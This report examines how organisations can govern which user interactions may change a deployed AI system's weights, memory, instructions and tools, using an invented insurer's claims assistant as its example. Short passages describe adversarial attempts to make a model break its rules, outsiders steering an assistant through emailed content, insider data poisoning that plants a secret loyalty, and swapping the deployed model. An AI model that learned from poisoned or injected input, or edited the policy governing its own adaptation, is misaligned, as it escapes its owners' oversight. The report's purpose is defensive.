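# Governing which user interactions may change a deployed AI model

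## How a deployed model changes through use

Continual learning is lasting change in a deployed AI system caused by what it encounters in use. Examples include a chatbot that saves a user's occupation and uses it a month later, and a coding assistant that its developer retrains on its recent sessions with programmers. An update is any lasting change to a deployed system's weights, memory, instructions or tools.

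Ordinary software changes when its maker ships a new version. A system that learns from use can also change when a customer complains, an employee corrects a draft or somebody uploads a document, and that person may not know that they have had a lasting effect. An organisation that runs such a system has to decide whose interactions may change it and which kinds of interaction may do so. It also has to decide what the system must never learn, and how to test, record and reverse what it does learn.

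### Learning before release and learning after it

Until recently, developers kept a model's learning separate from its use. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (2026) describes the usual cycle as train, freeze, evaluate, deploy. Freezing keeps the numbers inside the model fixed while people use it. To improve the product, the developer collects feedback, trains a new version, evaluates it and releases it to replace the old one.

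The same post illustrates the difference with a fictional coding assistant, CodeBot. Under the usual cycle, users work with one fixed version of CodeBot for months until a second version replaces it. If CodeBot learns during deployment, its weights change whenever users accept, reject or correct a suggestion. The original safety evaluation gradually stops applying, and after six months users are working with a model that no evaluator has seen. The keynote *What happens after we solve continual learning?* raises the same concern about alignment, the work of making a model behave as its developers intend, because many alignment techniques also assume a single static model.

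Writers disagree about how much the term "continual learning" covers. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative uses it only for changes to weights and explicitly excludes stored memories and document retrieval. Transformer's January 2026 article *Teaching AI to learn* draws the same line. It compares Claude, Anthropic's assistant, to the man in the film *Memento* who cannot form new memories and tattoos clues on himself. He can check his notes, but he has not learned anything. The distinction matters because an owner can delete a harmful document, but nobody knows how to reliably remove one harmful pattern from a model's weights.

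For governance, the more useful definition of a change to a deployed model includes changes to its stored text as well as its weights. *Learning in a world of notes* (2026), by Engram, a startup that builds memory for AI systems, describes text such as notes, wikis and skill files as the main way today's agents accumulate knowledge. A policy that covered only weights would miss most of the changes now taking place.

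### Training in plain words

A language model is a network of simple units joined by connections. Each connection has a weight, a number that sets how strongly one unit affects another. The weights start out random. The training algorithm gives the model an example, measures how far its output is from the desired one, and adjusts the weights slightly in the direction that would have reduced the error. After many adjustments, what the model has learned is spread across the weights, with no single weight storing a particular fact.

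Fine-tuning continues a model's training on a smaller set of material, such as an insurer's past letters. In reinforcement learning, the model makes an attempt, a person or program scores it, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. Preference tuning makes a model more likely to give answers that people rated well. Its best-known form is reinforcement learning from human feedback. Ratings are stored in a log and become a learning signal only when a training process uses them.

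Fine-tuning can damage abilities a model learned earlier, because it changes the same weights those abilities depend on. Researchers first saw this problem, called catastrophic forgetting, in small networks more than 35 years ago. One common way to limit the damage is an adapter, a small set of extra weights that developers train while the original model stays fixed. Removing the adapter restores the original model exactly. The most popular kind, low-rank adaptation (LoRA), replaces a large table of weights W with W + BA, where B and A are two thin tables whose product has the same shape as W. If W has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it holds about 16.8 million numbers. If B has 16 columns and A has 16 rows, together they hold about 131,000, less than one per cent as many.

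### The parts that can change

A working agent consists of a model and its harness, which is the instructions, tools, memory and code around the model. Memory and tools have their own rows here because they change differently from the rest of the harness.

| Part | How long a change lasts | Can a person read it? | Usual reach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Context | Until the session ends | Yes | One conversation |
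| Memory bank | Until someone edits or deletes the entry | Yes if it holds text; no if it holds numbers | One user, or everyone who shares the bank |
| Instructions and harness code | Until the next edit | Yes | A team, an organisation or everyone |
| Tools | Until someone alters or removes the tool | Yes, for a person who reads code | Every agent with access to the tool |
| Weights | Until later training overwrites it or the owner restores an older copy | No | Everyone whose requests go to that model |

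Context is the text in front of the model when it answers, including the conversation so far and any documents the harness has fetched. By early 2026 several models could hold one to two million tokens (word fragments), and two million tokens is the length of about 25 novels. A correction typed into a conversation affects the answers that follow but disappears when the session ends, so it is not an update on its own. It becomes one if the product carries the conversation, or a summary of it, into the next session.

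A memory bank sits outside the model. The harness searches it and copies the relevant entries into the context. People can freely edit entries written in plain text, so the essay *angles of attack for continual learning safety* recommends steering the field towards designs that people can read and control. It also says that text probably won't be the best choice everywhere, since some lessons are more efficient to store in weights.

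Some memories are not text. In a launch press release that KBEW 98 Country reposted, Engram gives the example of a 70,000-word legal contract. The file takes up about 400 kilobytes, but a model's internal memory of it while reading can exceed 100 gigabytes. Engram trains a model ahead of time to compress what it learns from such material into a memory it can reuse on every query. This saves computing, but a supervisor cannot check the memory line by line.

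Instructions and tools tend to get less attention than memory, although changing them often has wider effects. One sentence in an instruction file can alter every answer a team receives. A changed tool can alter what an agent writes and also what it does, such as which database it searches or how it calculates a payment.

### Persistence, scope and reach

Regulators and auditors need more exact terms than "the model was updated". *A Six-Dimensional Taxonomy of Post-Training Adaptation Techniques with Applications in AI Governance* (Afdideh, Seoane and Abtahi, 2026) classifies 48 techniques for changing a trained model. Its six dimensions are mechanism, goal, data requirements, persistence, scope and model type. Persistence and scope matter most when a model learns from use.

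Persistence describes how long a change lasts. Five of the categories are enough to describe the systems discussed here:

- Session-Ephemeral: context supplied for one request or session, which then clears.
- Version-Persistent: material outside the weights that the owner maintains under version control, such as a production system prompt or a document collection.
- Scheduled Permanent: changes to weights at planned intervals, or after a planned amount of data.
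- Ad-hoc Permanent: unplanned changes to weights, for instance an emergency correction.
- Unbounded Cumulative: changes to weights that build up from a stream of data with no fixed end.

The line between periodic retraining and learning from an open-ended stream is not sharp. Afdideh and colleagues note that retraining becomes continual learning, in their narrower sense of the term, once developers add new data in small steps and constrain each step to prevent forgetting. The difference matters because an organisation can describe a quarterly retraining and its tests in advance, but cannot list everything a model will learn from an open-ended stream.

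Personal memory fits this scheme less neatly. An assistant's notes about a user persist like a Version-Persistent artifact, but that category is meant for artifacts whose versions are kept. If the assistant rewrites its notes without saving an earlier copy, the notes persist, but no one has the record needed to undo the change.

In this taxonomy, scope means how much of the model's structure a change affects. Whole-Model changes modify every layer, and Partial changes modify a designated subset. Modular changes add a separable part, such as a swappable adapter, without modifying the base model. Input/Output-Space changes, such as prompts and retrieved documents, don't modify any weights. Many current systems combine a fixed base model with an adapter, and add prompts and retrieved text for each request.

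A change's reach is the set of people whose use of the system it affects, and an organisation needs to record it separately from structural scope. A one-line instruction to every customer's assistant alters no part of the model but has the widest possible reach, while a fully retrained model that serves one person has Whole-Model scope and a reach of one. An organisation that judged importance by structural scope would underrate the first change and overrate the second.

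Afdideh and colleagues also leave output filters, moderation rules and human review out of their taxonomy because these do not modify the model or its inputs, but they say regulators may still care about them. A complete change record would therefore need entries beyond those in the taxonomy.

### How learning in weights compares with learning from text

Two experiments from 2026 suggest what an organisation would lose by not allowing any changes to weights, even if text memories are easier to read and delete.

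*CLaaS* (Fallah, Naihin and colleagues, 2026) presents a prototype that trains an adapter while the model is serving requests. The system stores each exchange with a score. Once enough exchanges have accumulated, a separate process trains the adapter on a random batch of them. The server then loads the updated adapter without stopping. The published procedure has no approval step between training and serving.

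One test used Qwen3-8B, a small open model. It had to follow several complicated rules in a system prompt while a second model tried to talk it into breaking them. The attacker adapted as the defender improved. Across 100 scenarios, the unadapted model followed its rules 27.2 per cent of the time. Supplying earlier examples as context brought no improvement, with a rate of 24.1 per cent. The best of three training methods, one that can learn from text feedback as well as scores, reached 75.2 per cent. It also lost 4.2 percentage points of its earlier performance, compared with 8.9 for the context method.

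The gap is large, but the experiment measured forgetting only on earlier scenarios from the same task and did not check whether the model had become worse at anything else. An automatic checker supplied the scores, whereas a live product would often have to rely on hurried or mistaken users. The loop was also sensitive to its settings. With one of the weaker methods, performance improved as the limit on reusing each exchange rose to 25 training steps, but became unstable at 50.

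The second experiment combined the two approaches. Engram gave agents a fixed set of notes and then used reinforcement learning to train an adapter on tasks that required those notes. The agents read the notes but never wrote them. They worked in three settings: a synthetic law firm with about 100 million tokens of files, the data warehouse of a synthetic office-supplies business, and a snapshot of Engram's own internal workspace. In a typical task, an agent had to work out which of two sets of onboarding instructions was current and answer from it.

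Training raised accuracy on held-out tasks by 7 to 20 percentage points, at roughly 5 to 30 per cent of the cost of building a good text memory in the first place. After 23 million tokens of edits to the notes, a model trained on the original version still beat an untrained one. Engram attributes this to the model having learned how to use notes, such as when to go back to the source document, rather than simply memorising their contents.

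Engram sells this kind of training. The experiment also trained each model against fixed notes instead of updating it continuously from live users. It still matters for oversight because, if training changes how an assistant reads its notes, a supervisor can approve every line of them without approving everything the assistant will do with them.

### Products in December 2026

In January 2026 Transformer reported that the weights of leading models stay frozen once a company deploys them, and that telling a chatbot it did well does not change them. As far as their makers have disclosed, this is still true of the leading general-purpose assistants in December 2026. These assistants learn about their users through memory. Hornstein's November article *A Startup Emerges From Stealth With Highly Personalized AI* reports that ChatGPT remembers details about its users and what they look up, and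 that Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code uses an "auto memory" to take notes on preferences and feedback.

User feedback can still change the shared weights of these assistants, but more slowly, when a developer collects it and uses it to train the next release. This happens faster in specialised products. Cursor, which makes a programming tool, has retrained its coding model on data from live use as often as every five hours.

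Other companies sell organisations the means to run a similar loop themselves. *Microsoft rolls out new first-party models and updates to agentic AI* (Dotson, 2026) reported on 17 November that Foundry, Microsoft's platform for building agents, now has a preview feature that lets experts rate and comment on records of an agent's work. Foundry can also apply reinforcement learning to supported models using an organisation's own data. Each improvement then becomes the baseline for the next. An auditor would want a stricter baseline, because a long series of small approved changes can produce a model very different from the last version that anyone evaluated in full.

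Noeri, a startup that recently raised $110 million, offers companies specialised AIs that learn from "every task, failure and correction" and refine their own tools, according to its website, *The plural of intelligence*. The computer scientists Yejin Choi and Carlos Guestrin wrote the site's vision statement. In January, Transformer quoted Choi's warning at Davos that earlier safety tests may stop being valid for models that keep learning after deployment.

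A personal model whose weights change constantly is still mostly an ambition. Sequoia Capital's *Memory and Continual Learning* says that two of Engram's founders imagine everyone having "their own model that's always training". Engram's current work is more limited. General Catalyst's *Our Investment in Engram*, an investor's account, describes training a customer's knowledge directly into weights. Engram's *Expression of Interest* (2026), a job posting from July, says the company is working with Microsoft, Notion and the legal AI company Harvey. In late August, AI Engineer's *Enterprise AI memory and agent infrastructure* still listed the Microsoft 365 work as a pilot. These projects centre on an organisation's shared knowledge, so they would affect a team or a company. First Person Labs, the startup in Hornstein's article, wants models more personalised than current memory features allow.

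Researchers are also working on models designed to change as they run. Google's Titans design adds a small memory module that updates its own weights in response to surprising input, while the core model stays fixed. A later Google approach, Nested Learning, updates different layers at different speeds. Bing Liu, who wrote a textbook on continual learning, told the publication Transformer that Nested Learning was not a breakthrough and probably made the model "forget a little bit less". The model used to demonstrate it had at most 1.3 billion weights, a tiny fraction of the estimated size of a leading commercial model.

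### An insurer's claims assistant

In an invented example, a home and motor insurer runs an AI assistant that answers customers' questions about their claims, drafts letters and suggests what evidence to request. The assistant combines a fixed base model from an outside supplier with an adapter that the insurer retrains every month.

Customers use the assistant to report damage and ask about the progress of their claims. Claims handlers assess the claims and correct the assistant's drafts. Each supervisor is responsible for a team of handlers and the rules the team follows. The model owner is the employee accountable for the whole assistant, including which version is in service.

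The assistant can learn through three channels. Personal memory stores notes about one customer or one handler. Team instructions are a text file that the assistant reads whenever it works for a given team. The monthly adapter contains the shared weights, which affect everyone.

Suppose a handler on the household team is dealing with a claim for a burst pipe. The assistant's draft asks the customer for a plumber's report, and the handler deletes the request because the insurer does not require a report for claims under £500. If that correction goes into the assistant's personal memory for the handler, the drafts it writes for that handler change the next day. The handler can read the note and delete it if the threshold changes.

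If the correction were added to the team instructions, it would change drafts for every handler on the household team. If someone typed £5,000 by mistake, the error would be visible in the file, and the supervisor could restore the previous version, provided the insurer had kept one.

If the correction goes into the monthly training data instead, it joins thousands of others. The new adapter might learn the £500 rule, but it might also learn something broader that nobody wrote down, such as asking for less evidence on all small claims, including motor claims. The model owner couldn't fix this by deleting a sentence. They could go back to the previous month's adapter, but that would also discard everything useful the assistant had learned since.

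## Who may cause a change

Adaptation authority is permission to cause, propose or approve an update, and an organisation must grant it separately from permission to use the system. The handler who deleted the request for a plumber's report had permission to read the claim and edit the letter, but that doesn't determine whether the correction may change a colleague's drafts or the shared weights.

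### Roles and attributes

Organisations already control who may open a file or pay an invoice, usually by one of two methods. In role-based access control, an administrator attaches permissions to a role, such as "claims handler", and then gives people that role. In attribute-based access control, software approves or denies each request based on facts about the person, the object and the circumstances. For example, a supervisor might be allowed to approve a change to an instruction file only if the file belongs to the supervisor's team.

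Controlling what a system learns requires a combination of roles and attributes. If the insurer used only roles, the motor supervisor could rewrite the household team's instructions, because both teams' supervisors hold the same role. Attributes alone would let the insurer express any rule it liked, but an auditor would have to work through every condition to find out what a handler can change.

People often hold several roles at once. OpenAI's *Managing feature access with role-based access control in ChatGPT* describes ordinary roles as additive, meaning that a member has a feature if any of their roles enables it, even if another disables it. According to Anthropic's *Manage custom roles on Enterprise plans*, roles in Claude combine the same way, so an administrator cannot use one role to remove access that another grants.

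That is convenient for features such as web search, but it creates a problem for learning. A handler who covers for an absent supervisor holds both roles for the week and could approve their own proposals. Rewriting either role would not help. The insurer needs a separate rule, overriding both roles, that different people must propose and approve each update. ChatGPT's Lockdown Mode overrides roles in this way, since it can block network features even for a member whose ordinary role includes them.

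### Use, propose, approve, apply

Four permissions are easy to merge:

- **Use:** ask the assistant questions and act on its answers.
- **Propose:** put forward an interaction, or a written change, as a possible update.
- **Approve:** decide that a proposed update may go ahead.
- **Apply:** make the change, by editing the file, starting the training or loading the new weights.

When an assistant saves a note that a customer prefers email, the customer exercises all four at once, and the note affects nobody else. Combining them is riskier when users share the model's weights. The CLaaS prototype had no approval step between training and serving, so anyone allowed to use such a system would also be allowed to change it for everyone.

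Vendors already set separate permissions for skills, which are packaged instructions that an assistant loads for a particular kind of task. OpenAI's *Skills in ChatGPT* lists different permissions for creating, using, uploading, sharing, publishing and installing them. The install permission is the most powerful, since a member who has it can add a skill to colleagues' assistants, which then use it automatically. Anthropic has separate permissions for sharing a skill with named colleagues, with groups and with the whole organisation.

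### The allow-list

Four properties of an update determine whether someone has the authority to cause it. They are the role *r* of the person whose interaction supplies the learning signal, the type of interaction *i*, the component *c* that would change, and the reach *s*. The organisation writes a list *L* of permitted combinations. The software then accepts an update for consideration if and only if

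(*r*, *i*, *c*, *s*) ∈ *L*

and refuses everything else, including combinations that nobody thought of when writing the list. Security engineers call this default deny.

The insurer has four roles and three components that can change (personal memory, team instructions and the adapter). Suppose it recognises five types of interaction (a request to remember something, a correction to a draft, a rating, a direct edit and an uploaded document) and three levels of reach (one person, one team and everyone). That gives 4 × 5 × 3 × 3 = 180 combinations, of which the insurer permits five.

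| Whose interaction | Type | Component | Reach | Who approves | Who applies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Customer | Request to remember a preference | Personal memory | That customer | The customer | Software, at once |
| Claims handler | Request to remember a preference | Personal memory | That handler | The handler | Software, at once |
| Claims handler | Correction to a draft | Team instructions | The handler's team | The team's supervisor | Software, after approval |
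| Supervisor | Direct edit | Team instructions | The supervisor's team | A second supervisor | Software, after approval |
| Claims handler | Correction to a draft | Adapter weights | Everyone | The team's supervisor for each example; all supervisors for the release | The model owner |

The model owner appears only in the last column. Only the model owner can start weight training, but the training examples come from handlers. If the insurer recorded only who started each run, every change to the weights would appear to come from the model owner, and a customer's complaint could be trained into everyone's assistant on the model owner's authority.

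If a customer asks the assistant to remember that the insurer never requires a plumber's report below £5,000, the software refuses to add this to the team instructions because no row lets a customer change them. The handler's correction about the £500 limit can go to the supervisor, who decides whether to accept it. The list doesn't check whether a correction is true, though, because a handler's mistaken correction has the same four properties as a correct one.

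Default deny also matters when a vendor adds features. In Anthropic's role editor, roles granted "All capabilities" automatically gain new capabilities as they launch. If an administrator chooses "Only selected" instead, a new way of changing the assistant stays off until someone enables it, as the allow-list requires.

### What the assistant may do after it learns

The allow-list governs who may change the assistant, but not what the assistant may do after a change. Suppose the insurer lets it pay claims under £200 without a handler because it made few errors in tests in September. In October the model owner loads a new adapter. The assistant keeps the same name, login and tools, but it is no longer the system that was tested.

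*Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (Shajari, 2026) proposes a scheme, ACCA, in which a principal (the person or organisation that authorises the agent) declares a ceiling on what the agent may do. The agent's effective authority is what it may do at a given moment, and it can shrink or grow beneath the ceiling as the evidence changes. Only the principal or another authorised governance process can raise the ceiling, so learning can never raise it.

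Evidence has to pass two checks before it can support any authority. In slightly simplified notation, the usable evidence at time *t* is

*E\** = { *e* : Valid(*e*, *t*) and Applicable(*e*, *X*) }

where *X* is the current state of the agent and its surroundings, including its memory, learned skills and adapters. The September report is still valid in October, since the testers measured what they said they measured. It may no longer be applicable, because it describes the old adapter. If so, the claims that rested on it lose their support, and the insurer's policy might cut the assistant back from paying claims to recommending payment. New tests on the October adapter could restore the permission.

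Shajari does not treat every learned change as a reason to reduce authority. For example, a new note that a customer prefers email would probably not affect the case for automatic payments.

An agent's authority can also change between the time it gets permission for an action and the time it carries the action out. ACCA gives each version of the agent's effective authority a number, called an epoch. In Shajari's example, a trading agent gets approval for an order under epoch 41, and the order waits in a queue. New evidence then lowers the agent's trading limit, and the epoch becomes 42. The software that guards the final step rejects the old order, which needs fresh approval. The insurer could apply the same rule to a payment approved on Friday and due to go out on Monday.

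Shajari tested a prototype in controlled trading scenarios. The scenarios covered default-deny rules, authority that shrinks and recovers with the evidence, different policies, and changes that should have no effect. They also tested whether a local gateway would reject out-of-date orders before the orders reached a simulated broker. Shajari presents the results as evidence about one implementation in one domain. They don't show that the method would work for insurance claims or prevent harm in general.

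For a learning system, the hardest part is writing the conditions under which old evidence still applies. If the insurer makes them too loose, the September tests will cover every later adapter, and if it makes them too strict, automatic payments will stop every month. The insurer must make that judgement itself and can record it in ACCA.

### Suggestions that wait for an operator

*KYA* ("Know Your Agents"; Quadri, 2026) describes a second system in which software can propose a change but cannot make it. The system is an open-source layer that scores the risk of AI agents and checks their actions against policy. Its adjustable weights determine how much factors such as an agent's access to a sensitive tool add to its risk score. They are not language model weights, and KYA does not retrain a language model.

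Quadri's running example is a bank with four agents that process loan applications. After an incident elsewhere in the industry, a central service recommends that banks treat a sanctions-screening tool as riskier. KYA passes the recommendation through four gates. The first three check its digital signature, its expiry date, and whether the change would make the policy stricter, in that order. The last is, by default, approval by the bank's operator. Until then, the recommendation is only a pending suggestion. Quadri lists "never autotune" among the rules that the software enforces while it runs.

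The stricter-only requirement, which Quadri calls only-tighten, also applies to each organisation on a shared platform. An organisation may make the platform's default weights stricter for itself but may not loosen them. KYA also rejects any risk multiplier below 1.0, so nobody can register a combination of factors that makes an agent look safer. A careless operator who approves everything could still cause many false alarms but could not weaken the policy this way.

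The only-tighten rule works because a risk score has an obvious strict direction, but many claims rules don't have one. For example, raising the threshold for a plumber's report from £500 to £1,000 weakens a check against fraud but also saves honest customers money. Shajari handles such cases by treating the old and new sets of permissions as incomparable when a change narrows one permission and broadens another. The insurer could apply the only-tighten rule to payment limits and tool access, but a supervisor would still have to judge changes to the report threshold.

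Quadri reports that KYA detected 89 per cent of 1,200 adversarial probes and passed all 36 combinations in a compatibility test across four databases. These figures measure attack detection and portability, not how often operators approve a bad suggestion or reject a good one.

### Administrator controls in workplace assistants

The main workplace assistants give administrators some control over memory. The table summarises what the vendors state in GitHub's *Managing Copilot Memory for an organization or enterprise*, OpenAI's *Memory FAQ (Business Version)*, Anthropic's *Use Claude's chat search and memory to build on previous context*, Microsoft's administrator guidance and related help pages. GitHub's and Microsoft's features are still in preview.

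| Memory | Whose activity creates it | Reach | Who can read it | Who can delete it | Who can switch it off |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GitHub Copilot, repository facts | Users with write access | Everyone with Copilot Memory in that repository | All contributors to the repository | Repository owners and administrators | Repository administrators; stored facts remain |
| GitHub Copilot, personal preferences on business plans | The user | The user | The user and administrators | The user and administrators | Administrators or the user |
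| ChatGPT Business | The user | The user | The user | The user | Owners, which deletes members' saved memories; or the user |
| Claude Team and Enterprise | The user | The user | The user; owners only through data exports | The user | Owners, which deletes everyone's memories; or the user |
| Microsoft 365 Copilot | The user | The user | The user; administrators through search tools | The user and administrators | Administrators or the user; saved memories remain |

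Most of these memories affect only one person, which helps explain why the vendors let the same person propose and approve them. Repository facts affect more people, and they are the only entries in the table that any vendor ties to a level of access. A contributor with read-only access to the code can benefit from these facts but cannot cause new ones to be created.

Before GitHub Copilot uses a stored fact, it automatically looks up the code that the fact cites, and it uses the fact only if the current code still supports it. Owners can review facts, but only after Copilot has stored them. Copilot can even take facts from a proposed code change that the team closed without accepting, which leaves the automatic check to catch any facts that depend on the rejected code. Since May 2026, according to GitHub's *Copilot Memory has more controls for deletion, scope, and the Copilot CLI* (2026),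 the prompt that asks permission to store a memory has also shown whether it will be saved as a personal preference or used for every contributor.

Memory defaults also differ. On GitHub's business plans, an administrator has to enable memory for the organisation, and it is then on for every user who doesn't opt out. On Claude's Team and Enterprise plans, an owner has to allow it and, according to Anthropic's *Claude's memory works everywhere, and you decide what's in it*, each user then has to turn it on. Microsoft leaves it on unless an administrator turns it off. OpenAI's *Managing workspace settings in ChatGPT Enterprise* explains that owners and administrators can set memory separately for different roles.

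An administrator who can turn memory off may have little control over what it stores. Microsoft states that administrators cannot restrict the type of information Copilot adds to memory, and that the audit log in Purview, its compliance tool, does not record memory actions. Anthropic logs when an owner turns memory on or off, but not when a member edits it. GitHub logs when administrators export or delete memories and when users opt out. An insurer that relied on these controls could stop the learning or, in some products, remove a bad memory, but it could not require a supervisor to approve a memory before it is saved.

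Vendors offer more suitable places than memory for rules that affect a team. Microsoft's *Use memory with agents in VS Code* advises teams to keep reviewed requirements in custom instructions or version-controlled project documents. Anthropic lets an organisation require review before a member publishes a skill to its shared library, and this requirement also applies to each later version.

### Shared accounts, agents and outsiders

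An allow-list depends on knowing who is using the assistant. If three handlers at a branch office share a login and one of them saves a preference, the drafts of the other two change as well. The rule against approving one's own proposal also fails, because the software identifies accounts, not people. The simplest remedy is to let shared accounts use the assistant but not change it.

Group chat raises the same difficulty. OpenAI's *Workspace agents security overview* explains that an agent keeps a separate memory for each user in ChatGPT but one memory per channel in Slack. In Slack the agent also generally relies on shared connections to other software, because Slack cannot pause a run to check the identity of each person who uses the agent. An insurer would have to treat the channel as a team, and membership in it as permission to influence what the agent remembers.

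Permissions are harder to set for agents that act for a user. A handler might have an email agent that reads customers' replies and passes corrections to the claims assistant. If the agent inherits all of the handler's permissions, it can make hundreds of proposals overnight in the handler's name. If it has none, the handler has to copy every correction across by hand. A reasonable compromise is to let the agent propose changes but never approve them, and to record both the agent and the person it acts for. Similarly, in Quadri's KYA, an agent's misconduct also counts against the agent that delegated the work to it.

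Shajari argues for trusting agents with less than their users. Employers can tolerate broad permissions for staff partly because staff have professional duties, supervisors and careers to lose. A handler who is able to approve an odd request may stop and ask first. Software has no equivalent restraint unless somebody builds it in. Shajari also argues that an agent's own adaptation process must not be able to rewrite the policy that governs it, so the insurer's assistant should have no means of editing the allow-list.

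People without an account can influence an assistant through the material it reads. According to OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT*, memory can draw on connected apps such as Gmail, depending on the plan and region. Microsoft's personalisation uses Outlook emails and Teams chats. A customer's email could therefore shape what a handler's assistant remembers. The insurer should assign that learning signal to the customer who wrote the email, not to the handler who received it. Otherwise customers can propose team instructions by emailing a handler who is allowed to propose them.

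A workplace assistant can also have memories from an employee's personal use. When an employee merges a personal ChatGPT account into a Business workspace, OpenAI moves the account's existing memories too, and the employee cannot undo the merger. The assistant then starts with preferences it learned when no workplace rules applied.

### When authorised people disagree

Access control can show that two people both have authority, but not which of them is right when they disagree. The household supervisor might approve examples in which the assistant asks for little evidence on small claims. The motor supervisor might approve examples in which it asks for a photograph of every dent, and both could be right for their own teams.

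The two policies can coexist in team instructions, because each file serves one team. In the adapter, examples from both teams train the same weights, so the result might be a mix of the two policies or the habits of whichever team sent more examples. A cap on each person's contribution would limit the effect of one very active handler but would not resolve the conflict between the teams.

If several organisations provide a user's Copilot subscription and their memory settings conflict, GitHub applies the most restrictive one, so Copilot uses memory only when all of them have enabled it. That works for an on/off setting but doesn't help with the plumber's report, where a rule that is stricter about fraud is harsher on customers. Letting the latest edit win would be worse, because it rewards whoever edits last. The insurer does better to limit each disputed rule to the smallest scope where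 people agree on it, and to name one person who decides when a rule has to apply to everyone.

### Insiders and separation of duties

Some people will misuse authority they legitimately hold. A supervisor could loosen the team's instructions to get a friend's claim approved. The model owner could add fifty examples to the training set after the supervisors approved it, or skip training and load a different adapter.

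*ML research directions for preventing catastrophic data poisoning* (2026), from the research organisation Forethought, considers a far more serious version of this threat. It names employees of AI companies among those who might poison training data, which means deliberately adding material that teaches a system something its owner does not want. The concern is a model with a secret loyalty, and the author thinks such attacks become potentially catastrophic only once AI matches human experts at AI research. The paper describes itself as a rough research note and contains no measurements. Two of its proposals would still make sense for an insurer. One is to record all training data so that nobody can alter the record unnoticed, and the other is to prevent anyone from swapping the deployed model for one with different weights or a different prompt. In January 2026 the author suspected that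 leading AI companies did not reliably prevent such swaps.

The usual defence is separation of duties, under which no one can complete a sensitive task alone. In the insurer's table, the model owner can train and load an adapter but cannot approve the examples or the release. This protects the insurer only if the version in service is the approved one. Quadri's system checks this by computing a fingerprint of an agent's approved definition, including its prompt, model and tools, and flagging a mismatch if somebody later edits the definition. The insurer could use the same method to compare the approved examples with those used in training.

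Review processes often don't cover the reviewers themselves. Anthropic's training material for administrators states that nobody can approve their own submission to an organisation's skill library. According to Anthropic's support page, a reviewer's own submission skips review and goes live immediately, or after a security scan on Enterprise plans that use one. Both statements can be true, but together they mean that the people with the most power over the library can change it without a second opinion.

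Control over the roles is even more powerful. Anthropic warns that a member who can manage identity and access can edit their own role and expand their own permissions, and advises organisations to give this power only to trusted administrators. Requiring a second person's approval is a stronger control than trust, so the insurer should require two people to change the allow-list, neither of them the model owner.

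Separation of duties has limits. Two people can collude, and a small firm may have only one person who understands the training process. A supervisor with a long queue may also approve proposals without reading them, so that one person makes the decision even though the record shows that two people agreed to it.

### Wide or narrow authority

The main argument for giving many people authority is that they know different things. Handlers deal with unusual claims that their supervisors never see, and customers notice when a letter makes no sense to someone who has just had a flood. If only supervisors' corrections counted, the assistant would learn only how supervisors think claims work. Restricting authority also slows corrections. Handlers who can't get an outdated rule changed may put the correction in their personal memories instead, which leaves the insurer with many private versions of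 the same rule.

Users also have a claim over an assistant that serves them. Requiring a supervisor to approve a customer's request for large print or short replies would be intrusive. Anthropic's decision to stop owners from viewing or editing a member's individual memories supports this claim, although owners can still obtain the entries through exports.

The claim is weaker for employees than for customers. Suppose a handler tells the assistant to shorten letters by leaving out the complaints procedure. The instruction is saved in the handler's personal memory and affects only that handler's use of the assistant, but every customer who receives one of those letters loses information they may need. The allow-list's measure of reach does not capture this effect on customers. The insurer should let handlers set preferences for how they work with the assistant, but treat anything that changes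 what customers receive as a team instruction.

The argument for narrow authority is that each additional person who can change the shared weights is another source of errors and another account that an attacker could steal, and nobody can reliably remove one bad lesson from the weights afterwards. Neither side has much direct evidence. Shajari and Quadri tested whether software enforces its rules and detects attacks, not whether a wider or narrower group of contributors produces a better assistant.

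The choice is less stark if the insurer separates permission to propose a change from permission to approve one. It can let many people propose changes and few approve them, with fewer approvers for changes that have wider reach. But reviewing proposals takes time. A supervisor with ten handlers who each correct ten drafts a day would receive 100 proposals, which would take more than three hours to review at two minutes each. The insurer therefore cannot treat every correction as a proposal, even from someone authorized to make proposals.

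## Which kinds of interaction may count

Even a claims handler who has permission to propose changes produces many interactions that the assistant should not learn from. The handler rates some drafts, edits others, ignores a few and asks for poor ones to be redone. Any of these actions could supply a learning signal, the part of an interaction that a system turns into an update. The insurer wants the assistant to learn to do good work, but it can only record what people clicked, typed or kept. People sometimes approve bad work or reject good work, and a few do so deliberately.

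### What each signal measures

| Learning signal | What it records | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Rating | Whether someone liked or disliked an answer enough to click | Few people rate, and they may like an agreeable answer that is wrong |
| Acceptance or rejection | Whether someone was willing to use a suggestion at that moment | Busy people accept text they haven't read |
| Edit | What someone changed before using the output | The change may reflect taste, or facts the assistant never had |
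| Follow-up message | How someone reacted | Politeness resembles approval, and silence could mean anything |
| Written correction | What someone thinks was wrong, and perhaps why | The person may be mistaken, or right about one case only |
| Task outcome | Whether the job succeeded by some stated measure | The result may arrive months later or depend on other people's work |

Ratings are easy to collect, but users give few of them. *Benchmarking Agentic Review Systems* (2026) reports on a public website where an AI system reviews research papers. Across 1,360 completed reviews, users upvoted about 1.5 per cent of the system's comments and downvoted 1.0 per cent. The downvotes were informative, since 71 per cent of the downvoted comments were false alarms, nitpicks or unreasonable requests for detail. But another 6 per cent came from errors in reading the uploaded file, which better reviewing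 would not fix, and a downvote alone does not show which kind of problem caused it.

Behaviour is more plentiful than ratings but harder to interpret. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes how Meta improved the AI characters that people chat with on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. Meta trained models to predict five user signals: replying within ten minutes, a "love" reaction, a thumbs-up, a thumbs-down and written feedback. These signals stayed noisy despite extensive filtering, so Meta based its main reward on trained annotators' comparisons of pairs of answers. It ended up using only the predictions for replies and thumbs-ups, and only to select examples for further training. A claims assistant would have even less reason to use replies as a signal, because a customer who gets a complete answer doesn't need to write again.

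Annotators disagree too. In one of Meta's experiments, three people judged each pair of answers, and the researchers trained a reward model to predict which answers people would prefer. Training raised its accuracy from 66.8 to 70.9 per cent on pairs where all three people agreed, but accuracy stayed at about 59 per cent when the test used one person's label for each pair. Models trained on single labels did just as well on the unanimous pairs, so noisy labels were good enough for training but not for testing. Nie and colleagues warn that tasks requiring factual precision may need stricter agreement, and stating a customer's policy excess is that kind of task.

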